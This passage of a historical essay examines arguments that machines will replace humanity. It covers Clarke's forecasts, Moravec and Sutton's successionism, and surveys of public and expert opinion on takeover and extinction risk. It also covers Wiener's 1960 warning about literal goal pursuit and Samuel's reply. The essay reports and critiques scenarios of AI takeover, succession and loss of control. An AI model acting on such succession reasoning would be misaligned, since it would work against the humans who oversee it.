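The 1970s figure must have been a forecast when the book came out. The 1962 edition said that a computer as complex as the brain would fit on a single floor of the Empire State Building. That agrees with the table, since ten thousand cubic feet would fill a room about thirty-two feet square with a ten-foot ceiling.

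Density in the table rises tenfold in the first decade and a hundredfold in the second, which leaves a gap of a factor of a thousand by the mid-1970s. The gap would close in about 1990 at the faster rate and in about 2005 at the slower one. Memory chips reached this density by the earlier date. A hundred billion per cubic foot is about 3.5 million per cubic centimetre, and by 1990 manufacturers were selling chips that stored four million bits in a package smaller than a cubic centimetre.

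Clarke also claimed that a machine equal to a brain need be no bigger than a matchbox, because electronic parts were already a million times faster than neurons. One part could do the work of a million neurons in turn, so ten thousand parts could replace all ten billion. At the density he gave for the 1970s, ten thousand parts would take up about a sixth of a cubic inch. But faster parts don't reduce the amount of memory needed. While a part does one neuron's work, the machine must still store what the others have learned.

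Clarke's count of neurons was too low. The brain has about 86 billion, in roughly half the space he allowed, so they are packed nearly twenty times as densely as he thought. At his average rate of progress, this correction adds only about eight years.

The more serious mistake was to count a neuron as one switch. McCulloch had said that nerve cells were just small electrical relays, and Clarke kept this assumption while laughing at the conclusion. Physiologists were already abandoning the assumption. In 1959 Theodore Bullock summarised in *Science* a newer view that a single nerve cell is a complicated processor of information. A neuron receives signals through thousands of connections, or synapses, which differ in strength and change with experience. Its branches combine some of those signals before they reach the cell body. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London needed an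 artificial neural network five to eight layers deep to imitate one detailed computer model of a cortical neuron.

The brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses, or about two thousand trillion per cubic foot, which is twenty million times Clarke's figure for the 1970s. If one component has to match one synapse instead of one neuron, electronics improving at his average rate would reach the brain's density in the mid-2020s. Storage again reached it early. A terabyte memory card the size of a fingernail, on sale since 2019, has more components per cubic foot than the brain has synapses.

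So the correction moves Clarke's date by about thirty years but does not undermine his answer to the skyscraper argument. By his own estimate, however, engineers had matched the brain's density in about 1990, and no computer of 1990 could think. Clarke had carefully qualified his claim with "if the problem was merely one of space", but space was not the only problem. In a postscript to the 1999 edition, he admitted that building anything like HAL, the talking computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had proved far more difficult than any of the enthusiasts had imagined.

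### Merging with machines

Clarke thought that joining machines would be fun, at least for a while. A person might plug into a spaceship, submarine or television network and for a time become it, and he guessed that driving a racing car gave only a faint version of that thrill. He took the idea from Bernal's 1929 book. In the 1962 edition he wondered what Bernal, by then a sixty-year-old Fellow of the Royal Society, thought of his youthful indiscretion.

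In 1964 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane woke from a cancer operation with three tubes in him and wrote to Clarke that, to judge from some science fiction, it was a foretaste of the future. Clarke recalled the letter in Times Higher Education's *Galactic gadgetry*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Inching Closer to Clarke's Prediction* points out that in the novel of *2001*, replacing body parts eventually leads to giving up flesh and blood altogether.

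Others expected the partnership to last. Time's *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's* reports that John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College and a pioneer of computing, foresaw a union of two living species, each completely dependent on the other. People would supply the computers with electricity, spare parts and offspring. This union would last only while computers needed those services, and Clarke expected them to learn to look after themselves. He thought that people would then be a hindrance and would have to go.

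For some years after 2005, a strong chess player working with a program could beat the same program playing alone. That advantage seems to have disappeared as the programs improved, and a person who overrules one now usually chooses a worse move. Clarke expected partnerships between people and machines to end this way, but chess is a small test of his prediction because winning is the only goal, and no one has to decide what to aim for.

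Humans might merge with machines without anyone dying, which bears on whether becoming obsolete would be a loss. If a woman replaces her failing organs one by one, and at each step still remembers her life and cares about the same people, it is hard to say when a human being was lost. But this is reassuring only if she still exists at the end. Clarke predicted that the machine part would discard the organic part, so it matters a great deal whether she was in the organic part.

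### The optimum human population

By 1968 Clarke imagined a gentler ending. In "The Mind of the Machine", his second essay on the subject for Playboy, he asked how many people a world run by machines should contain. The astronomer Fred Hoyle had once suggested to him that nobody needs a world with more people than one person could ever meet and know, which Clarke put at between 10,000 and 100,000. He added a generous allowance for duplication, wastage and special talents and arrived at a million.

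About three and a half billion people were alive that year. Clarke thought a population could shrink to any target in a remarkably short time. If every couple had one child, numbers would halve with each generation and, without anyone being killed, reach a million after about twelve generations, or three hundred years.

He also mentioned a quicker method, in which machines that regarded more than a million humans as an epidemic might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150, though he hoped this would not be necessary. The joke's arithmetic is sound, since about one person in 2,300 scores above 150, which would have left roughly one and a half million people. *A Wicked Remark from Arthur C. Clarke*, a 2001 post to an internet mailing list, shows that at least one reader remembered the joke and doubted that his own IQ was high enough.

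The million survivors live well. They are mostly nomads, with homes they can move anywhere on earth within a day, and the land has largely gone back to wilderness. The machines keep to the deep sea or to orbit and have a culture that people cannot understand. Clarke compared the arrangement to the Amish of Pennsylvania, a farming people who reject much of the technology around them and prosper inside a society that doesn't share their ways. He saw no reason it couldn't remain stable for many centuries. After that the machines might leave for the stars, and people would have to run their own affairs again.

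The Amish comparison is less reassuring than Clarke meant it to be. American law protects the Amish's land, and they can appeal to that law in court. Their neighbours are human, with motives they understand. The larger society has also never set an optimum number of Amish, whereas Clarke settles on an optimum number of people before he describes how they will live.

The two essays describe futures for humanity that are hard to reconcile. In the first, people are at best pampered specimens in a museum, and their species is mortal. In the second, they have a good life with no set end, provided that education improves enough to save them from boredom. Clarke admitted at the end of *Profiles of the Future* that he had pursued contradictory possibilities, each as far as it would go, and said he was unrepentant. In a talk of about 1970, he said that ultraintelligent machines would probably arrive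 by 2001 and that nothing after that could be predicted. He spent the rest of the talk on communications satellites, education and household robots.

### How reviewers took the book

Most reviewers of *Profiles of the Future* treated it as entertainment. Kirkus Reviews (1962) called Clarke the high lama of science fiction and compared his endless aeons to "avant garde advertising copy". The reviewer complained that "man, as we've known him, vanishes completely", meaning that the book should have said more about society and culture, but did not say whether Clarke's forecast was wrong.

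Michael Crichton, then a student at Harvard and later a best-selling novelist, reviewed the book favorably for the university newspaper in April 1963. In *The Shape of the Future*, he praised its accurate explanations of current science and argued at length about rockets and whether New Yorkers would stay up until three to watch the Olympics. He also warned that Clarke was "not always serious about his predictions". He did not discuss the chapter on obsolescence and evidently saw no need to, though he later wrote *Westworld*, a film about murderous robots.

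In a blurb for *Profiles of the Future*, the publishers promised that by 2100 machines would be "more intelligent than the most intelligent human beings". They listed this alongside gravity control and human immortality, so it can't have looked like a warning. Winner took the chapter seriously fifteen years later, but as an example of a way of thinking about technology, and he did not ask whether the machines could be built.

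### Whether there is nothing to regret

Clarke thought the idea of hostile machines absurd, so he asked only whether humanity's peaceful end would be sad. He imagined Neanderthals complaining about the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, with his ugly vertical forehead. He wrote that any Neanderthal philosopher who gave the right answer, that their replacement was no loss, would probably have ended up in the cooking pot.

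The joke works because the reader belongs to the people who survived. A Neanderthal who expected his people to vanish, and was sorry about it, would not have been mistaken. Neanderthals died out about forty thousand years ago, but in 2010 geneticists found that people outside Africa carry one or two per cent of their DNA, so some of them had children with the newcomers. Those newcomers loved their families and feared death, much as Neanderthals presumably did. In 1968 Clarke expected machines to differ from us far more than that, with goals that would become "wholly incomprehensible to us".

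Clarke then quoted Nietzsche's line from *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* that man is a rope stretched between the animal and the superhuman, and added that this would be "a noble purpose to have served". In Nietzsche's book, the superhuman is a goal that people strive towards by overcoming themselves. Zarathustra contrasts it with the last man, who is comfortable, takes no risks and believes that he has invented happiness. Clarke's nomads of 1968, with every need met and nothing left to discover, look rather like the last man. Man's purpose as a rope is a good one only if what comes after him is worth reaching, which is the point in dispute.

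Clarke wrote that "No individual exists for ever" and asked why the species should be immortal. It probably won't be, but that only makes extinction unsurprising and doesn't show that it would be no loss. People grieve even though everyone dies, and they see a death at nine very differently from a death at ninety. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years and ours has existed for perhaps three hundred thousand, so extinction now would be early.

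In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler set out a deeper problem with comparing a person to a species. He asked readers to imagine that humanity had become infertile, so that nobody alive would die early but no one would come after them. Scheffler thought most people would find this more disturbing than their own deaths, because much of the point of curing a disease, building a school or writing a novel depends on the people who will come later. If he is right, individuals can accept their own deaths partly because they expect others to go on living, which weakens Clarke's use of that acceptance as a reason to accept the death of everybody.

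Clarke's remaining argument appeals to a wider point of view. He granted that fears about technology were justified "from the self-centred, human point of view", but said that this would soon cease to be the most important one. The argument is serious because if machines came to have richer lives than ours, and in greater numbers, an impartial observer might well prefer their world.

But the argument requires such machines to be conscious. Clarke assumed they would be, and neither his count of components nor his list of clever programs shows whether he was right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the alternative in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a civilisation full of technical marvels with nobody to enjoy them, "a Disneyland without children". In that case, no other point of view would have replaced the human one.

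Even if the machines were conscious and happy, some philosophers would not call human regret at being replaced a prejudice. According to Winner, writers like Clarke thought it merely outdated species chauvinism to complain about being left out of the final scenes. Bernard Williams defended something close to that chauvinism in his late essay "The Human Prejudice". People can care what happens to humans without proof that humans matter most to the universe, just as a father can care about his daughter without proof that she is exceptional. Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would go better without us, and thought that a person who sided with them would have misunderstood something. This defense has limits, because loyalty to one's own kind has excused a great deal of cruelty. Such loyalty may justify declining to be replaced, but it would not justify mistreating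 conscious machines that already existed.

### Heirs, children and successors

Later defenders of the argument dropped the comparison with Neanderthals and described the machines as humanity's children. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) that intelligent machines would be our progeny. He wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Minsky wrote in *Scientific American* in 1994 that robots would inherit the earth, "but they will be our children".

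Moravec's comparison of machines to children is better than Clarke's because it explains why someone might be glad to be replaced. Parents accept that their children will outlive them, and many hope to be surpassed, but children do not usually cause their parents' deaths. Parents also know roughly what they are passing on, because a child shares their nature before they have taught it anything. A machine shares only what its makers manage to put into it, so whether it is their heir depends on how well they do that. Moravec expected his machines to begin with human culture, and some to begin as copies of human minds, so he had more right than Clarke to call them heirs.

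Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training programs by reward), made the case again in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things tend to gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. He encouraged people to think of it positively and said they could choose whether to regard the machines as their offspring.

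Sutton's four steps are all about what will happen, so they cannot show that it would be good, even if they are all true. The first is a reason for worry. Dr Gall, who was not recommending the result, gave much the same explanation for why nobody stopped the Robot factory.

By 2026 the idea had a name and some organised supporters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes "AI successionists", whose views have gradually gained momentum. Some of them, such as the writer Daniel Faggella, explicitly oppose human suffering and destruction but are open to digital species replacing humanity. The paper also mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion around an artificial godhead. It warns that people might be persuaded to hand over the job of setting humanity's goals. Machines would then not have to seize control, the prospect that had troubled Clarke in Minsky's remark.

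*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the reasoning of people who differ about AI risk, and several of its optimists sound like Clarke. One argument is that machines can hibernate and repair themselves, which makes space travel far easier, so they could carry a human legacy beyond the earth even if biological humans die. This has some merit as insurance against a dead planet, since a legacy is better than nothing, but it is no reason to let humans die. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) expects that, if AI does displace humanity, it will probably do so gradually and without violence, through an intelligence that is more stable, more rational and less fallible. Those are good qualities in a tool, but few people would list them first among the things they value in a friend. A successor might have all three and still lack most of what people would miss.

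*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts human extinction as an existential catastrophe on the explicit assumption that nothing else would carry on humanity's prospects. This assumption separates the two camps, and the paper says that anyone who allows for successors must first define continuity. Moravec could define it in terms of inherited culture and copied minds. Clarke would find this harder because he expected machines to develop goals that humans could not understand, so nobody could check what the machines had kept.

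## How widely the scenario was rejected

Pollsters did not ask the public about thinking machines until the 1960s, and the best-known surveys of the period did not include a question about whether machines would replace humanity, so the claim that most observers rejected the idea rests on mixed evidence. The weakest evidence is reviewers' silence. Crichton reviewed Clarke's book without discussing the chapter on obsolescence, probably because he thought the idea too fanciful, but he may just have been more interested in rockets. Newspaper coverage and scientists' remarks on the radio are better evidence, though most of them concerned the narrower question of whether a computer was a kind of brain.

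### Giant brains in the newspapers

On 14 February 1946 the University of Pennsylvania showed reporters ENIAC, an electronic calculator that the US Army had paid for during the war. It weighed thirty tons and contained more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. Arthur Burks, the mathematician who gave the demonstration, pressed a button and ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in one second. It then worked out the path of an artillery shell in twenty seconds, ten seconds less than the shell would have spent in the air. People with desk calculators needed three days for the same job.

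Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, examined the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles about the machine. Many called it a brain, often a magic, wonder or robot brain. A Philadelphia paper said it was faster than Einstein, and the New York Post noted that it would not mind the baby yet. The Los Alamos Times called it "a mathematical Frankenstein", but also praised its speed and freedom from mistakes. The tone was mostly delighted. None of the headlines Martin reprints suggests that such machines might replace humanity. The nearest thing to a threat is a boast that ENIAC did the work of 20,000 people.

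The people who built and used the machines immediately objected to the word "brain". The War Department told reporters that ENIAC did not replace creative human thinking, and John Mauchly, one of its two inventors, said much the same. Later that year Mauchly wrote to a schoolchild that a calculating machine could do arithmetic but not algebra. Douglas Hartree, a British mathematician who had tried ENIAC out, complained to The Times of London about its headline "An Electronic Brain", but newspapers kept using the word.

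Martin blames journalists for the public's exaggerated idea of computers and says scientists tried to correct it. Natale and Ballatore (2017) dispute this in *Imagining the thinking machine*. They read about two hundred articles published in Scientific American and New Scientist between 1950 and 1975, and found researchers promoting the idea themselves. Kemeny, for instance, wrote that there was no conclusive evidence of an essential gap between man and machine. Natale and Ballatore's evidence is better on this point because Martin worked mainly from headlines, which scientists do not write. So the experts never all agreed, even on whether machines could come to match people.

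### Manufacturers and Soviet journalists

Companies that sold computers had a commercial reason to dislike the image of the computer as a giant brain. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* reports that the historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that the firm doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. The industry responded with a public relations campaign, and its representatives testified before Congress.

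The campaign's message was that computers would not destroy jobs, and at first the figures seemed to support it. In 1961 the Bureau of Labor Statistics studied twenty companies where a large computer had affected 2,800 employees, and found that only nine had been laid off. Yood thinks this is a little misleading, since some companies moved people to other departments or waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant. A manufacturer would have denied that its product destroyed jobs whether or not it did, so the campaign is poor evidence of what anyone in the industry believed. It is no evidence about the fear that machines would replace humanity, which was not what worried office workers.

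Soviet writers attacked thinking machines for political reasons. In January 1950 Time put the Harvard Mark III computer on its cover with the question "Can Man Build a Superman?" According to History News Network's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, Boris Agapov, the science editor of the Soviet Literary Gazette, replied that May. He mocked the capitalist's "sweet dream" of replacing class-conscious workers, and soldiers who might refuse to fight, with obedient robots.

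Agapov had more or less summarised the first half of *R.U.R.* He ridiculed the wish for such robots but did not show that it was impossible to fulfil. Wiener had warned that computers would devalue the human brain as earlier machines had devalued the arm. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii went further than Agapov, claiming that Wiener's school concluded from this that a large part of humanity must be exterminated, which Wiener had never said. Neither critic had read Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, and Soviet libraries withdrew it after Agapov's article. Other journalists took that article as a signal from above and joined in. Their articles show what editors thought was safe to print in 1950, but they are very weak evidence of what Soviet engineers or readers expected of machines.

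### The scientists on BBC radio

BBC radio is a better guide to scientific opinion, because its producers invited scientists to speak for themselves, usually for about twenty minutes. Jones (2016) reviewed the scripts from 1946 to 1956 in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*. Hartree told listeners in December 1946 that computers might have "a limited amount of judgement", but he objected to calling them brains. The Manchester mathematics professor Max Newman, the physicist Donald MacKay, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Wolfe Mays also thought it misleading to say that such machines could think.

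Some scientists did take the likeness between brains and machines seriously. The zoologist J. Z. Young compared brains with calculating machines in his 1950 Reith Lectures, and thought biologists could learn from the comparison. W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist, built small wheeled robots he called tortoises, which steered towards lights and backed away from obstacles. Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer before anyone had built one, was the most committed. In May 1951 he said that a suitably programmed computer would behave like a brain, and admitted that most scientists probably regarded the phrase "mechanical brain" as "a mere newspaper stunt".

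Five of these eight speakers were sceptics, and Turing thought he was in a minority. According to Jones, mathematicians and physicists tended to dismiss the idea of a thinking machine, while people with a background in biology were more open to it, with Turing and Jefferson as the exceptions. Several of the talks had few listeners because they were broadcast on the Third Programme, which in 1949 had about one per cent of the BBC's domestic radio audience.

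Wiener is the only broadcaster Jones knows of who saw that computers might raise social problems. In April 1951 he warned that a few factory owners could make quick fortunes while their former workers had no jobs. Turing should be counted too. Towards the end of his talk, he said that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than we do. He called this danger "remote but not astronomically remote", and thought people could reasonably be anxious about it. Few scientists of his standing took the prospect of replacement seriously in public, and he gave it only a minute or two.

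### Surveys of the public

Robert S. Lee of IBM carried out the first well-known survey of what ordinary people thought about computers. He published it in Public Opinion Quarterly in 1970, but Martin dates the interviews to 1963. Lee's team read statements to about 3,000 American adults and asked whether they agreed. Some statements were about benefits. Others were claims that computers can think as a human being thinks, that there is no limit to what they can do, or that "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening".

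Lee then looked at which answers went together. People who agreed with one statement about the benefits of computers tended to agree with the others, and the same was true of the statements about thinking machines. But people's answers to the first group of statements did not predict their answers to the second. Many people evidently saw computers as both useful tools and awesome thinking machines, so the popularity of computers in the 1960s doesn't show that the public had dismissed the more alarming ideas about them.

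*The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) reports a Canadian survey with more relevant questions. The federal Department of Communications commissioned it from the Social Survey Research Centre to find out whether people would accept computer terminals in their homes. Interviewers questioned 1,030 people across the country in June 1971. The percentages below combine "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree".

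| Statement | Agree | Disagree | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers can think the way humans can | 14 | 77 | 9 |
| Computers will take over our personal lives | 28 | 60 | 11 |
| Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| People are going too far in using computers | 43 | 38 | 19 |
| There is almost no limit to what computers can do | 53 | 30 | 16 |
| Computers will cause unemployment | 71 | 24 | 5 |

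More than twice as many people disagreed with the second statement as agreed with it. This is the best evidence that most of the public rejected the idea of a takeover, though more than a quarter of Canadians agreed with the statement.

Twice as many people thought computers would take over their lives as thought computers could think like humans. So at least half of those who expected to be taken over did not believe computers could think that way. They had independently arrived at something like Butler's argument from dependence.

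But the statement was about personal lives, and respondents probably did not picture machines governing the country. The Social Survey Research Centre checked which answers went together. People who agreed that computers would take over their lives also tended to agree that computers would cause unemployment, threaten family life and turn individuals into numbers. The statement about thinking was grouped with those about accuracy and good decisions. The pattern was loose, but it suggests that people were worried about large organisations treating them as numbers. About half of the sample knew computers mainly as the source of their bills.

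Before the main survey, the Centre held small discussion groups in Toronto and Montreal. In Montreal the researchers noticed a general fear "of man being taken over by 'robots'", and some people there spoke of the computer almost as a supreme being. But the main survey found somewhat less fear in French Canada than elsewhere. Even a careful interviewer can mistake the views of a few talkative people for those of a whole province. Similarly, the anecdotes and cartoons that make up much of the evidence for the 1940s and 1950s may not show what most people thought.

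Ahl's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* reports the answers of 843 people in the United States and Germany, whom his magazine for computer hobbyists, Creative Computing, questioned between February and July 1975. About a third had some training or experience with computers, which was far from typical. The full results appear in the magazine's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society (Understanding of Computers)* (1976), which counts 300 adults and 543 young people. (Ahl's summary mistakenly gives the adults' share, 36 per cent, as that of the young people.) Of the adults, 73 per cent agreed that computers are a tool just like a hammer or a lathe, and 92 per cent agreed that nobody today can escape their influence.

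Ahl concluded that people did not feel particularly threatened, but he asked only about small threats. His four questions on the subject covered escaping the computer's influence, election forecasts, being treated as a number, and isolation from other people. Respondents had no way to say on the questionnaire that machines might one day take control.

Morrison's *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983), conducted in Australia, found more unease than the public had shown in 1971. Respondents worried about losing their jobs and about how much control computers could have over their lives.

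### The computer scientists' poll of 1972

Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who became head of machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, published the only known poll of specialists from the period. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in Nature, reported the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Powell found the questionnaire in the archives of a 1972 meeting at the Villa Serbelloni in Italy, where Michie gave it to the participants on the first and last days (*The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, 2023). Michie asked when machines would reach the intelligence of an adult human, whether human culture would be enhanced, unaffected or left to atrophy, and how great the risk was of an ultimate "take-over".

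About half of the computer scientists who answered the last question called the risk negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

Michie did not give exact numbers for these answers or say how many of the 67 replied to the question. If all of them did, about half means 33 or 34 people. Even a random sample of 67 has a margin of error of twelve percentage points, and there is no sign that this one was random. The poll therefore rules out near-unanimity among specialists, but it can't show whether those who saw a negligible risk were a narrow majority or a narrow minority.

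Some lists of old forecasts probably count the same poll twice, making it seem that a second poll confirmed the first, according to *Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) includes a table that appears to contain the first poll's data. The paper's own study instead asked experts when particular AI products would arrive and whether people should want them.

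The computer scientists did not expect any of this soon. AI Impacts reports that they split about evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty for a machine with adult human intelligence. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) puts the median at fifty years, which pointed to 2022, and notes that this was more cautious than almost all later surveys. Most respondents also thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. A computer scientist could consistently believe that and also believe there was a substantial risk of things going badly wrong many decades later.

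Differences in wording could account for much of the gap between the experts, about half of whom saw a serious risk of takeover, and the Canadian public, only 28 per cent of whom expected one. The Canadians had to agree that computers *will* take over, whereas Michie's respondents only had to say that there was a substantial risk. Someone who put the chance of takeover at one in five would have disagreed with the Canadian statement and might well have ticked "substantial" on Michie's form.

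Specialists could also be expected to be less dismissive, because a scientist who thought that no machine could ever match a human mind would have been unlikely to spend his career trying to build one. The sample therefore left out many of the people who would have rejected the first step of the argument for replacement, the kind of people often heard on the BBC.

Most reviewers of Čapek and Clarke dismissed the idea that machines would replace humanity, if ignoring it counts as dismissing it. The sceptical scientists on the radio dismissed it too, as did most of the Canadian public, if the question is whether they expected computers to take over their lives. But the people trying to build intelligent machines in 1972 did not mostly dismiss the danger. Perhaps few of them expected a takeover, but about half would not call the risk negligible. Nobody asked them about replacement, which goes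 further than takeover, and quite possibly fewer would have taken it seriously.

### Surveys of the 2020s

Recent surveys do include questions about extinction. For the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. Some were asked how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the species, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others were asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI systems, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second probability should be no higher than the first, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The discrepancy shows how much the answer depends on what the question brings to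 mind.

Michie's words can't be converted directly into these percentages, because whether a probability is negligible depends on the outcome. A 5 per cent chance is negligible for rain but not for an aeroplane crash. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. If that counts as substantial, specialists were divided in much the same way as half a century earlier, although the machines had changed greatly.

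In a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts. They fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. These labels are close to Lee's, but Field's clusters were groups of people, while Lee had found two attitudes that one person could hold together. Seventy-eight per cent of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though someone who thought a catastrophe very unlikely could also agree with that.

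The public's answers also depend on what pollsters ask. In a YouGov poll in the summer of 2025, 43 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The 28 per cent in the Canadian survey expected a much less severe outcome. People can worry about something without expecting it, so the difference between the two figures does not show that opinion changed. Later that year the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that 64 per cent of Americans thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Someone can want proof of safety without having any view on how likely a disaster is.

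## The objection that a machine can do only what it is told

Around 1950, when computers broke down often, people at computing conferences often said that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, except when it malfunctions. The remark helped reassure people who had read about computers as "giant brains". It is a popular form of Lovelace's objection, and if it holds, people stay in control of even the cleverest machine.

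Ada Lovelace made this point in 1843, in notes to her translation of an account of Babbage's Analytical Engine, which he never finished. Her notes were longer than the account, and she wanted them to prevent exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She still thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could state the rules of harmony in a form it could use, but the ideas would have come from whoever stated the rules.

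Lovelace never saw a computer run, but Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who restated her objection in 1960, had spent years of his spare time programming one to play checkers. His program had learned to beat him, yet he still maintained that it did only what he had told it to do. He was answering Norbert Wiener, who had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same kind of program.

### Wiener's warning of May 1960

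*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with the ordinary person's assumption that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. Many people inferred from this that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener thought this was why they had "pooh-poohed" the dangers and dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take control.

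Wiener based his argument partly on machines that learn. A game-playing machine that scores positions with fixed weights will keep losing to the same trick, but one that adjusts its weights in the light of past games may stop losing to it. He reported that after ten to twenty hours of learning, checkers machines could beat the people who had programmed them. The machines were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, but their human opponents found their play original.

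Wiener also worried about speed. He accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build, but thought they might do so only after it had finished its task. A driver who reacts too slowly will hit a wall even if his brakes work. Similarly, the operator of a fast machine may have an off switch but not know that it is time to use it. Wiener compared him to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because his limbs send him no information about where they are.

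Wiener's last argument was that a machine might achieve its goal literally and defeat the purpose behind it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation from the factory where machinery has killed his son. Wiener imagined a bottle factory with a program that maximises output. The owner might go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games might win on points and destroy the country it was supposed to defend. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

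The bottle factory is a poor example, because any owner would notice the full warehouse within days. A goal carried out literally does lasting harm only when people cannot see what is happening, cannot act in time, or cannot undo the result. The war machine meets all three conditions, since a nuclear exchange might be over within an hour.

None of this requires a machine that wants anything. But Wiener also compared machines to the clever Greek slaves of ancient Rome, who must often have dominated their masters, and he said that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. That comparison is weaker because the slaves already had wishes of their own when the Romans bought them, and it left Wiener open to objections about whether machines have a will.

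### Samuel's reply

*Science* published Samuel's answer on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and that "it does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people have put into a machine comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also specified.

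Samuel's own checkers program illustrates his argument. He gave it the goal of winning. After some practice it might play as though it intended to control the middle of the board, although he had never asked for that. Samuel considered this intention subsidiary, because the program derived it from his goal by a method of learning that was also his. He allowed that future programs might change their own methods of learning, or even design better machines, but somebody would first have to instruct them how to do so.

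Samuel's argument is better than Lovelace's because it takes learning into account. He added that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. But plenty of people who don't believe in magic think that human intentions also have causes, and tracing an intention to its source does not show that the source controls it. A child gets her habits from her parents and teachers through a brain that none of them designed, and they may be appalled by the result.

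### How the checkers program learned

Samuel described the program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* in 1959. He estimated that exploring every line of play would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of move, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. So the program looked only a few moves ahead, usually at least three and never more than twenty. It searched further when a capture was pending, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces means very little.

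It then scored each position it had reached, using weighted features such as the difference in pieces. To choose a move, it worked backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine. If one move could lead to a score of 20 or −7, depending on the reply, and another to 4 or 3, the program chose the second, because the opponent would answer the first with the reply that led to −7.

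Samuel gave the program two ways to learn. One was to memorise positions along with their scores. If the program always searched three moves ahead, a stored score already took account of the three moves after that position. When a later search reached the same position three moves away, the stored score in effect extended that search to six moves. The program saved the improved score too, so its effective search grew deeper with practice.

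With two kings against one, almost every line of play eventually leads to a win, so this method at first gave all of them a winning score and did not favor a quick win over wandering about the board. Samuel fixed this by subtracting a little from the score for each extra move, which he called giving the program a sense of direction. Several of his early attempts to make the program learn had failed because it lacked one.

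The other method was to change the weights. Samuel listed 38 features that he thought might matter, and the program used 16 at a time. Two copies of the program played each other. One kept its weights fixed, while the other, the learner, kept adjusting its own. The learner compared the score its formula gave a position directly with the score it reached by looking ahead. If looking ahead gave a better score, the formula had scored the position too low, so the learner gave more weight to the features that had favoured the position and less to those that had counted against it. When the learner won, the other copy received its weights. The program returned features that proved useless to the list and replaced them with others.

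After eight to ten hours of machine time, the program could play better than Samuel. He had given it the rules, the sense of direction and the list of features, but he did not know the right weights, or even whether some features were good or bad. Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc* in 1963 that the machine had beaten Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period. Samuel, who was no expert, then took some instruction, practised, and began to win again.

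Samuel's checkers program was never as strong as its reputation. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, people wrongly believed that checkers had been solved. Samuel wrote in his 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that a greatly improved version still could not outplay the masters. But the dispute with Wiener does not depend on how good the program was. The program had become a better player than Samuel by using weights he had not chosen.

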